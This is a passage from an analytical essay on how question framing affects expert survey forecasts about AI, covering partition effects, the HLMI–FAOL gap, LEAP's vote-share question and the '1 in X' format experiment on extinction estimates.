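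See, Fox and Rottenstreich instead average on a log-odds scale. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the even split gives each outcome odds of 1/(*n* − 1). Their version amounts to

ln(reported odds) = *w* × ln(1/(*n* − 1)) + (1 − *w*) × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) extends this idea to the whole list. In its model, a person wants to report probabilities close to their real beliefs but also prefers to stay noncommittal. The best compromise is to raise each of their own probabilities to a power between 0 and 1, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. If the other outcomes all seem equally likely, this gives the same answer as the log-odds formula, with a power of 1 − *w*.

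The two formulas give similar answers for moderate probabilities but not for small ones. The table shows what someone would report for an outcome they privately give a 2% chance, if *w* is one quarter.

| Outcomes listed | Even split | Weighted average | Log-odds version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 14% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 6.5% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 4% | 3% |

Under the weighted average, a person who gives the even split a weight of 25% cannot report less than 12.5% on a yes-or-no question, or less than 5% with five outcomes. Under the log-odds version, small probabilities stay fairly small and 0% stays 0%. The choice of formula therefore matters a great deal for outcomes such as human extinction, and for any ratio between two small probabilities.

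### The five-outcome question in ESPAI

A respondent who spread probability evenly over the five grades of long-run impact would give each 20%. In 2023 the mean answers, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%. All but the last are within ten points of 20%, which is consistent with many respondents answering evenly but doesn't establish it. Every mean would also be 20% if a different fifth of respondents gave each grade 100%.

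Individual answers are more informative. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave a probability above zero to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad". The other 36% gave 0% to at least one of them. Under the weighted-average formula, nobody with a weight above zero could give that answer, so either the list had no effect on these people or the log-odds version describes them better. Opinions clearly affect the answers too, because medians differed between surveys that offered the same five grades. The median for "extremely good" was 20% in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues and 10% in 2023, while the median for "extremely bad" was 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2023.

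A more direct test compares answers for "extremely bad" with answers to questions about a single outcome. Each respondent in 2023 also received one of three such questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording, medians and means, and Grace and colleagues give the share of respondents who answered 10% or more.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | 10% or more |
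|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", as one of five grades | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

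Someone who spreads probability evenly would give 50% to a single question treated as yes-or-no, but 20% to each grade on the five-grade list. The even-split account therefore predicts higher answers to the single questions. The means and the shares in the last column are higher for all three single questions, but only one of the three medians is higher.

The weighted average can't easily produce this combination. If beliefs and weights were the same in the first two rows, the means should differ by *w* × 30 points. They differ by about 7, which implies a weight of 0.24. But with that weight nobody could give less than 12% to a yes-or-no question, and at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less. Perhaps a quarter of them answered with the even split and the rest ignored the list, which would fit the means and allow a low median. But those who gave the even split would be above 10% on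 both questions, so they would not explain why the share at 10% or more rose from 38% to 47%.

The log-odds version fits the results better. Going from five outcomes to two multiplies the reported odds by 4 to the power *w*. With a weight of one quarter, an answer of 5% becomes 7%, which a respondent might round to either 5% or 10%. On the five-grade question, 20% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5% but less than 10%. If just under half of them moved up to 10% on the single question, the share at 10% or more would rise to 47%. A weight of one quarter would probably not raise the mean to 16%, but a weight of one half might, since it turns 20% into 33%.

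This is still weak evidence for an even split, because the questions differ in much more than the number of outcomes. The single questions describe "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", while the five-grade question mentions only extinction, as an example. Some respondents may regard disempowerment under benevolent machines as merely "on balance bad", or not bad at all. Support theory also predicts higher answers to the single questions, so the comparison can't separate the two theories. The single questions unpack the outcome by naming disempowerment, and they leave the alternatives to extinction unnamed, whereas the five-grade question names four.

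The single questions also don't assume, as the five-grade question does, that HLMI will exist. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of existing and, if it exists, a 10% chance of causing extinction, and sees no danger from lesser systems. Consistent answers would be 10% to the five-grade question and 8% to a single question. This difference should make the single answers lower, so it can't explain why they were higher and may even hide part of an effect.

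Also, the same people answered both the five-grade question and the single ones, so the comparison is not between separate random groups. Someone who has just given "extremely bad" 5% may repeat that number when asked about extinction, which would shrink any gap. Grace and colleagues suggest that the medians may be similar because most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or disempowerment. That could be true, but differences in belief could also have offset differences in starting point.

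### A narrower outcome with a higher median

The three single questions went to separate random groups. One covered extinction caused by AI advances, and another covered extinction caused by human inability to control AI. The second outcome is a case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. In 2022, with about 150 answers to each question, the medians were also 10% and 5%.

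In 2023 the median was 10% for the narrower outcome and 5% for the broader one, but the answers differed less than those medians suggest. Of the respondents asked about the narrower outcome, 51% answered 10% or more, compared with 47% for the broader one. Because many people choose round numbers, a difference of a few points around the halfway mark can move the median from 5% to 10%. A four-point gap between groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Even so, the narrower outcome should have received lower answers, and it had the higher median in both years.

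An even split can't explain this if people treat both as yes-or-no questions, because the starting point is 50% in each case. Support theory explains it more naturally. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" describes a way the disaster could happen, and a respondent who had not thought of it may find extinction more believable after reading it. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* can also accommodate such judgments, but only in an extended version that lets the strength of the pull toward an even split differ between lists. That version is too flexible to give a definite prediction for the two ESPAI questions.

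The third question is also narrower than the first, because it covers only the next 100 years. The mean answer and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more were both lower than for the first question, as they should be. A deadline restricts the outcome without suggesting a new way for it to happen.

### Varying only the list

ESPAI has never varied the partition alone. It came closest in a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. In 2023, half of the respondents saw a definition with four examples of such research, and the other half saw the same four plus a fifth, about bias in AI systems. The extra example made no difference to the answers. But this is only weak evidence of how people divide 100% among listed outcomes, because the examples were part of a definition and respondents were choosing a level of priority.

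Another ESPAI question asked 1,345 people how worried they were about eleven AI scenarios and let them add an "other", which only 115 did. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's participants neglected unlisted causes in much the same way, but the ESPAI respondents may have skipped "other" because writing in a scenario takes effort, and they were rating concern rather than probability. The 2019 survey's five grades and LEAP's three speeds of progress don't show how answers change with the list of outcomes either, because each was the only list used. The size of the partition effect among AI researchers therefore remains uncertain.

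ESPAI could measure this tendency with a small change to the five-grade question. All respondents would still suppose that HLMI will exist and read the same phrase, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A random half would divide 100% among the usual five grades, and the other half would divide it between "extremely bad" and "anything else". If the even split has a weight of one quarter, the weighted average predicts that the mean for "extremely bad" would be 7.5 percentage points higher with two outcomes than with five. The log-odds version predicts that the median would rise from 5% to about 7%.

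A third group could see nine grades, with extra steps such as "slightly good" and "moderately good" at the favourable end. These steps add outcomes but bring few new possibilities to mind. If the probability of "extremely bad" still fell, the number of outcomes would be a better explanation than unpacking. The five-grade question is conditional, but the effect could still appear there, since Fox and Levav found in *Partition–Edit–Count* that the grouping of events affects conditional probabilities too.

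### Answers near zero

The even-split account explains answers to the fixed-year questions less well. "Will this happen within ten years?" has two answers, so responses should be pulled towards 50%. Yet the median chance given for full automation within ten years was 0% in 2023. Under the weighted average, an answer of 0% is possible only if the even split has no weight. Under the log-odds version, it is possible only for someone who already believed it or rounded down a very small number. The pull towards 50% doesn't explain the low answer in either version.

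Respondents may instead treat the three stated years as dividing the future into four periods, the last of which includes "never". An even split over those periods would give 25%, 50% and 75% for the three years, but the 2023 medians for HLMI were lower, at 10%, 30% and 50%. If respondents were drawn towards the even split, their own estimates must have been lower still. This bias would have narrowed the gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, so something else would have to explain the gap.

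A defender of the account could reply that respondents have a finer partition in mind. Someone who pictures full automation as equally likely to arrive in any of the next twenty decades would begin with a 5% chance for the first decade and might round a slightly lower answer to zero. This reply is reasonable given the weather question, where many people with the yes-or-no wording thought of seven days anyway. But if analysts can choose the number of outcomes after seeing the answers, an even split can fit almost any probability up to 50%. To test the reply, surveyors would have to ask respondents which possibilities they considered, or randomly assign some to think in decades and others in centuries before they answer.

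## The view that the paired questions mean different things

Two answers can conflict only if they answer the same question. A villager can expect the next flood within twenty years and the collapse of the bridge in eighty without contradiction. A difference in meaning cannot explain the gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, because both kinds of question are about the same event. It is a more plausible explanation for the gap between HLMI and FAOL answers, and it clearly applies to a LEAP question about the speed of AI progress, whose answers the Forecasting Research Institute at first described incorrectly.

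### Seventy years between two milestones

AI Impacts asked about both milestones in 2016 so that its forecast of human-level AI would not depend on a single wording. Different respondents forecast each one. The table gives the years in which the aggregate forecasts reach 50%, as Grace and colleagues report them.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
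| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The fixed-year questions about FAOL stop at 50 years, but 2116 was 93 years away in 2023, so the date depends heavily on how the fitted curves continue beyond the answers. This may be one reason the FAOL date moved 28 years later between the first two surveys and then 48 years earlier, while the HLMI date moved by 1 year and then 13.

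The gap between HLMI and FAOL is large even in the raw answers, before any curves are fitted. In 2016 the median time to a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for FAOL. In the fixed-year form, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a thousandfold difference.

### Whether doing every task means doing every job

HLMI requires unaided machines to work better and more cheaply than people in every task, and FAOL requires the same in every occupation. Respondents to both questions must ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

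A pharmacist reads prescriptions, measures doses, notices when two drugs interact, reassures anxious customers and decides what to do first. If HLMI exists, machines can do each of these tasks better and more cheaply. Combining the tasks is also a task, so machines can do that too. Anything left over would have to be an advantage of being human, which the definition excludes. The pharmacist's job is therefore fully automatable, and the same reasoning applies to every other job, so HLMI entails FAOL.

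The entailment holds only from HLMI to FAOL, because machines could do every job and still fail at some task that no job requires. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and a consistent person would give it at least as high a chance by any given year. Survey respondents instead gave FAOL a lower chance. The wording of the FAOL question also favours the entailment, since it calls an occupation a "task" that machines could be built to carry out.

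A respondent who rejects the argument has to think that jobs contain something other than tasks. A machine-learning researcher could naturally think this, because they may use "task" to mean a well-specified problem with a measure of success, such as translating a sentence. On this narrow reading, machines could master every task and still be unable to do a job, because jobs also involve things that nobody specified in advance, such as a pharmacist calling the doctor about an odd prescription.

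Another part of ESPAI offers some indirect support for the narrow reading. Respondents estimate how far their own research area has progressed towards human-level ability at "the tasks studied in this area". In 2023, extending the past rate of progress gave a median of 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The projection covers one area at a time and does not account for acceleration, so the match with HLMI could be a coincidence.

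In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest two other readings. Respondents might think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they might take FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines.

The 2016 answers about particular jobs count against the physical reading. The median time to a 50% chance of automation was 30 years for surgeons, whose work demands great dexterity, and 50 years for AI researchers, who work mostly at a computer. The median for HLMI was 40 years. If respondents had left only physical work out of HLMI, it would still include AI research, so HLMI could not arrive before AI research was automated. The narrow reading of "task" allows that order, because choosing a research problem is hardly a well-specified task and HLMI would not have to include it.

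The adoption reading is right only if respondents overlooked the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" and expected people to keep some jobs for decades after machines could do them better and more cheaply. Some respondents may have expected this, but the surveys did not include a question about it.

### The assumption that science continues

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues undisrupted, so someone who fears a war or an economic collapse could give HLMI an early date and FAOL a late one without contradicting themselves.

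The 2023 fixed-year medians show how much fear this would take. They were 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50 years. Let *q* be the chance that science avoids major disruption for the next 40 years. The overall chance of HLMI in that time is then at least *q* × 50%. If HLMI entails FAOL, the chance of FAOL within 50 years must be at least as high:

10% ≥ *q* × 50%, so *q* ≤ 20%.

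For the missing assumption to explain the whole gap, a person with these median beliefs would have to see at least an 80% chance of a major disruption to science within 40 years. The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats the medians of two groups as one person's beliefs, but that level of pessimism would be extraordinary.

### What respondents have just been thinking about

Respondents reach the FAOL question only after forecasting when four named occupations, and one they expect to be among the last, will be automated. The order matters because full automation fails if even one occupation cannot be automated. A respondent who has just searched for the job that is hardest to automate has an obstacle in mind, while someone asked about "every task" may picture a typical task.

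Support theory predicts the same result. "Not yet fully automated" is a general description that covers many possibilities, including that surgeons or AI researchers are still at work. Naming some of these possibilities unpacks the description, which should raise its judged probability and so lower FAOL's.

Respondents' earlier answers also constrain their later ones. Someone who has just said that the last job will be automated in a century can't consistently say that all jobs will be automated in 40 years. The 2016 medians suggest that the answer about the last job largely determined the answer about FAOL.

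| Event | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% |
| Occupation picked as among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% |

The last two rows are almost identical, as they should be if respondents picked the right job. Thinking about particular jobs may therefore have improved the FAOL forecasts by making people consider difficulties that the HLMI group overlooked. It could also have made the forecasts too late, if respondents named jobs such as priest or judge, forgot that the definition excludes the advantage of being human, and then carried the distant date over to FAOL.

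The search for the last job can't explain the whole gap, because respondents forecast AI research before they begin that search. Their median chance of automating AI research within 20 years was already only 1%, a tenth of the figure for HLMI. In the fixed-probability form, the difference at that stage was much smaller. The forecast at the 50% level was 10 years later for AI research than for HLMI, and 50 years later for FAOL. Most of the gap in that form therefore appears only with the last job and FAOL, but the table can't show whether the search made people more pessimistic or they already thought some jobs were that difficult.

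### An experiment to separate meaning from order

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. A future survey could find out by independently randomizing whether each respondent forecasts "every task" or "every occupation", whether the five questions about jobs come first, and whether the respondent must assume that science continues. With the 2,488 answers that the two milestones received in 2023, each of the eight resulting groups would have about 311 people, and each of the three comparisons would be between one half of the sample and the other.

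If the gap comes from the meaning of the words, "every occupation" should get later dates than "every task" even without earlier questions about jobs. If it comes from the earlier questions, those questions should push the dates for both milestones later by a similar amount, and the choice between "task" and "occupation" should hardly matter. A mixed result is also possible, because questions about surgeons and salespeople might lead respondents to read "task" broadly. The wording would then matter only for respondents who had not seen those questions.

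A survey could also ask all respondents, after they make their forecasts, whether machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people might still be unable to do some job. Respondents who answer no accept that HLMI entails FAOL. If the wording still changed their forecasts, a difference in meaning would be a poor explanation. This check matters for anyone who wants to combine HLMI and FAOL into one forecast, because averaging the dates of two different events doesn't give a date for either.

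### A vote share reported as a probability

One of LEAP's first questions described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take up to five days, and in the rapid scenario, no human freelancer can outperform it. The scenarios also cover research, novels, household robots and driverless cars.

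Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of LEAP panelists in December 2030 would choose each scenario as "best matching" the progress made by then. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The original November 2025 report and *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement of the results, both presented these figures as the chance of each scenario occurring.

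Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that this left out the words "best matching". The slow scenario already includes considerable progress, and panelists who expected less had no lower option. They could choose "slow" as the closest match, so a high figure for it need not mean they expected AI to get that far. Bouchard also worried that such an ambitious lowest option would raise forecasts. Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, agreed to restore the missing words but defended the short list as a compromise between covering every possibility and limiting the burden on respondents. Murphy added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which suggests that readers understood the same description very differently.

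Bouchard's other objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The pseudonymous writer titotal developed this argument in December 2025. Let *p* be a panelist's probability that progress will be rapid, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if it isn't. Then

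expected vote share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Four panelists with very different beliefs could all answer 23%.

| Panelist | Chance of rapid progress (*p*) | Vote for "rapid" if progress is rapid (*a*) | Vote for "rapid" otherwise (*b*) | Expected vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | not needed | 23% | 23% |
| B | 10% | 68% | 18% | 23% |
| C | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| D | 30% | 65% | 5% | 23% |

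Panelist A is certain that progress will not be rapid but expects almost a quarter of the panel to disagree. The vote share equals the probability only for panelist C, who expects the panel to be unanimous and correct.

The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. According to titotal, the score uses squared error, so the best answer is the panelist's expected share. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be the median of the panelist's probability distribution over possible shares. With the same beliefs, panelist B would then answer 18%, panelist C 0% and panelist D 5%.

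Few panelists probably made such calculations while comparing three long scenarios. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, said in the discussion of Bouchard's post that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. Others may have given their own probability of rapid progress. The published averages could therefore mix answers to three questions in unknown proportions.

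The institute involved the panel because nobody can objectively measure whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count votes in 2030 and score the forecasts against them. Ezra Karger, who also co-wrote the report, told titotal that the question also separates one person's eccentric views from those of the panel. Someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict how everyone else will vote. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings because each had other support, and titotal accepted this.

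These are good reasons to ask about the panel, but they do not require a question about vote shares. The institute could equally score a forecast of the chance that "rapid" will win the most votes. For the four panelists in the table, that chance equals their chance of rapid progress, because "rapid" wins only if progress is rapid. As titotal points out, one expected share can't separate what a person believes about AI from what they believe about the panel. The proposed remedy is to ask for the person's own probability of each scenario, the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would choose a given scenario if it came about.

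By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it doesn't fix the answers of respondents who misread the question. LEAP's spring 2026 AGI question avoided this problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) used the same three scenarios but asked for the probability that each would be an expert panel's most common choice. Economists gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4% on average. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* made the opposite mistake, treating this average probability as a share of economists and reporting that 61% of them expect moderate or rapid progress. If every economist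 had given 61.4%, all of them would have thought such progress more likely than not.

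## The view that many respondents have no settled probability to report

Respondents may often have no probability in mind. The explanations so far assume that they have one, and that the question either distorts it or asks about something else. People can recall how many siblings they have, but if asked how many hours of their lives they will spend in queues, they have to work out a figure from whatever comes to mind, such as that morning's wait at the post office. The figure has some basis, since people in crowded cities will tend to give higher ones, but a question that mentioned airports might have produced a different answer.

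An AI researcher who is asked about human extinction may likewise have attitudes, such as worry or a sense that the field is moving fast, and turn them into a number only when asked for one. If the researcher also draws on the question's wording to produce that number, a different wording can change the answer without changing the researcher's opinion.

Some researchers answer without a ready-made estimate. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The two lowest of the five options were "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a little", for people who had discussed the subject a few times. Respondents who chose either option gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts reasonably argues from this that people already worried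 about AI do not drive the result. But respondents who can't remember thinking about the subject can hardly have worked out a probability beforehand.

By itself, this view predicts that wording will affect answers, but not in which direction. Explaining why fixed-year questions produce later forecasts than fixed-probability ones also requires anchoring, unpacking or the even split, all of which should have more influence on people who have no firm number of their own.

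### Five percent or one in fifteen million

The most striking evidence comes from members of the public. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various threats to humanity. For comparison, the organisers put the same extinction questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

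The organisers later asked the same pool of people for probabilities in a different format. Participants first read ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning during one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They were then asked to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of outcomes such as human extinction by 2100.

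| Group and format | Median: extinction by 2100 | Median: extinction by 2100 caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percent | 1% | 0.38% |
| Specialists, percent | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, percent | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The median for extinction from any cause was 5% in the percent version, which should have become about 1 in 20 in the odds version. Instead it was 750,000 times smaller, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The ratio between the two medians hardly changed. AI-caused extinction was two-fifths as likely as extinction from any cause in the percent version and half as likely in the odds version. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what individuals thought, but these suggest that people can have a fairly stable sense of how two dangers compare without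 having a stable number for either.

In the percent format, the graduates' medians were between those of the superforecasters and the specialists. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a September 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger recalled wondering at first whether the institute had learned anything by consulting the other two groups. That agreement is less reassuring after the second round, which showed that a plausible percentage can come from people who will soon give a vastly different answer.

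### What changed between the two requests

ESPAI compares groups that each see one form of a question, whereas the graduates answered both forms. But the organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, and everyone saw the percent version first. No group answered in percent twice, and none saw the examples but still answered in percent, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

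The format probably explains only a small part of the drop. People generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone expressing the same sense of danger in both formats would therefore give a smaller probability in the "1 in X" form. That form also makes tiny probabilities easier to write, since 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067%. It would still be surprising if this difference in perceived risk could reduce an estimate by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

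The examples are a more likely cause. Both medians were just below the 1 in 10 million chance of a newborn becoming president. In a later survey the institute removed the lowest examples, and Karger told 80,000 Hours that several people then chose the lowest one left. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. If so, the experiment gives no reason to treat 1 in 15 million as a more settled belief than 5%.

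Examples can also give people useful information. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that someone in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she reasoned that deadly stings were probably more common and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as correct. The comparison improved her estimate, but it also raised it at least fourteenfold, which shows that she did not hold her first answer firmly.

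The two medians may also exaggerate how many of the graduates changed their minds. Suppose 45% of a group consider extinction practically impossible and write 0%, while the other 55% write 5%, so the median is 5%. If a tenth of the group then moves from 5% to a tiny probability, the median becomes tiny, although nine in ten have kept their opinion. Karger described the public as changing its beliefs a lot, so the real shift was probably much broader than this. Data on how far each person moved would be better evidence than the medians.

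### Whether 5% could stand for something much smaller

In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, considered whether AI researchers who write 5% might mean a tiny probability. Her first reply was that someone whose true estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt they had to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may represent tiny fractions, but correcting them would not change the median and would hardly change the mean.

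This is a good argument against the idea that researchers have a tiny probability in mind and round it up, but it is less effective against the idea that they have no probability in mind at all. Someone who wants to express "unlikely, but worth taking seriously" on a scale from 0 to 100 may find 5% natural, because 0% and 1% look dismissive. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about whether AI would cause human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. Khan may have considered 15% low compared with other people's estimates, or she may have wanted a number that sounded modest, in which case her answer was not a judgment about probability.

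Grace also argues that the rest of the distribution doesn't fit the idea that respondents who answered 5% meant less than 1%. Many respondents gave answers as high as 10% or 50%. It would be strange if these were also failed attempts to write tiny numbers, or if many researchers truly put the risk above 10% but hardly any put it near 5%.

Higher answers do seem to reflect greater concern. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. A high figure is unsurprising, because these people chose to attend and had just heard the arguments. But an answer can show how worried someone is compared with other people even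 if they would give a different probability in another format. If researchers answered again in a second format and all the numbers fell, those who had given 50% might still be the most worried group, and those who had given 5% might still be near the middle.

Grace's most relevant evidence is that researchers who reported having thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. These researchers have had more opportunity to come across examples of rare events, so their answers should be lower if such examples permanently lowered people's estimates.

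But this comparison is not an experiment. Researchers who find the danger plausible have more reason to think about it, which could hide a lowering effect. They are also more likely to have seen other people's estimates, which usually come as percentages, and may have learned from them what a normal answer looks like. To separate these possibilities, a survey would have to show examples of rare events to a random half of the researchers.

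### Evidence since the original experiment

Grace said the effect was extreme and surprising and, to her knowledge, had appeared only once. She added that even if it proved widespread, it would still be unclear whether the lower answers were more reliable. The institute's survey with fewer examples supports the idea that the list matters, but the same organisation ran it on the same kind of participants. In 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" version on superforecasters or specialists. No replication with AI researchers appears to have been published by December 2026.

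AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people, and some have firm views about AI risk, so the effect on them would probably be smaller. But it could still matter, since an effect one-tenth as strong on a logarithmic scale as the one among college graduates would lower an estimate of 5% to about 1.3%.

LEAP may eventually provide better evidence. In a comment on *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Connacher Murphy wrote in November 2025 that the panel's surveys included tests of framing and of the way they collect answers, and that the institute would share more about them later. Murphy also objected to using the "1 in X" result as a general example of framing, arguing that it concerns the special difficulty of measuring low probabilities.

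That objection limits what the experiment can show about forecasts of HLMI. In 2023 the two forms of the timing question implied a 50% and a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years. The odds differ by a factor of 2.3, far less than the 750,000-fold difference between the extinction estimates. A researcher might have a settled but vague belief that HLMI is a few decades away, and pick different points within that range when answering different questions. The same defense doesn't work for the extinction estimates, because a belief that covers everything from 5% to 1 in 15 million is too vague to be of much use.

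Extinction and other catastrophes are therefore the best subjects for a new test. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported on a LEAP survey in which panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, and the chance of AI directly causing one on that scale. The institute could randomly assign panelists to answer such questions in percent or as "1 in X", and independently show half of each group a list of examples. This would show whether each change affects experts' answers.

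### The same people, months or years later

If people made up their answers from nothing, those answers should vary widely from one occasion to the next. Two surveys of AI forecasters have asked the same people the same question more than once.

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI survey. They received 84 responses and could match 49 of them to a forecast from 2016. Each of the 49 people answered in the same form as before. The group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57. The change was not statistically significant, but a substantial shift could go undetected in such a small group, so the result doesn't establish that the forecasts were stable. The shift may have depended on the form of the question, since only the fixed-year group had become detectably more pessimistic, but both groups were tiny.

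LEAP provides a larger sample over a shorter period. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, its panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists divide their probability among the levels, and each person's expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. Someone who gives a 50% chance to level 7 and a 50% chance to level 9 has an expected level of 8.

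The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. It reports that 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

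The 74% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one point is a wide margin on this scale, equal to the gap between credit cards and electricity. If expected levels followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and we ignore the small rise in the averages, replacing each panelist's second answer with a randomly chosen colleague's would still leave about 76% of pairs within one point. With a standard deviation of 1 point, only 52% would be that close, and a figure of 74% would imply a correlation of about 0.6 between people's first and second answers. Whether 74% is evidence of stable individual views, or merely of a panel whose members mostly agree, therefore depends on how spread out the answers are.

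The tournament offers better evidence that the numbers reflect lasting views. For four months, specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments, yet Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views. On one question where the groups moved closer, the gap shrank from about 5.5 to 2.5 percentage points, but the specialists' estimate was still roughly ten times the superforecasters'. People with no opinion about these risks should have been easier to persuade. However, the lasting view may have been a conviction that the danger was serious or remote, which participants could express with similar numbers each time.

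### Why a repeated question can't reveal the effect of its wording

A simple model shows why stable answers are not enough. Measure each answer in log-odds, and suppose that

answer = opinion + effect of wording + chance variation.

If the surveyor repeats the same question later, the difference between the two answers is

change in answer = change in opinion + change in chance variation.

Comparing a person's answers to the same question on two dates can't reveal the effect of the wording, because the wording was the same both times. The comparison would look the same whether that effect was zero or enormous. Someone might answer 5% in June and 5% the following March, yet have written 1 in 15 million on either date if the surveyor had used the other format. This is true even if the wording affects some people more than others, as long as it affects each person equally both times. Respondents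 who remember their first answer will look even more consistent.

A surveyor could separate the effect of the answer format from real changes of opinion by questioning everyone twice, several months apart, and randomly assigning people to four groups. One group would answer in percent both times, one would answer as "1 in X" both times, and the other two would switch formats in opposite directions. News about AI should affect all four groups similarly. If people have settled probabilities, those who switch should change their answers no more than those who don't. If the format shapes the answer, people who switch to "1 in X" should give much lower probabilities, and people who switch to percent should give much higher ones. The college graduates all switched in the same direction, so their answers can't provide this comparison.

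The surveyor could then show both answers, converted to a common format, to the people who had switched formats and ask which one they stand by. Grace doubts that people would stay with the lower numbers. If most chose the same figure regardless of which format they had seen first, they probably had at least a rough estimate all along. AI Impacts already has test respondents talk aloud while they answer, to improve its questions. Recordings of such sessions could also show whether researchers recall a figure or put one together on the spot.

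## Whether averaging over framings works, and which framing is more accurate

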